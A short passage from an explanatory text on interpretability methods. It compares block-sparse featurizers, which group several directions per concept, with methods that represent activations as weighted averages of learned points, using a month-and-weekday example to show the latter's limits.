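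Block-sparse featurizers work similarly. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a version that gives each concept a small set of perpendicular directions and keeps the concepts whose coordinates have the greatest combined length. A whole circle of colours can therefore activate as one unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) tested three versions on image models, and all three described activations more compactly than methods that give each concept a single direction. The concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. These results are encouraging for recovering curved shapes, but they may not carry over to text, which often lacks the continuous variation of images.

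Another approach represents an activation as a weighted average of learned points, with positive weights. These points can follow a single curve closely, but Bhalla and colleagues show that they cannot separate several curves the model has added together. If a text mentions both a month and a weekday, each learned point stands for one combination, such as "a Tuesday in March". Covering every combination would take 84 points, whereas using one direction for each month and each weekday would take only 19. One method of this kind, SpaDE, explained just 62 percent of the variation in Llama's activations.
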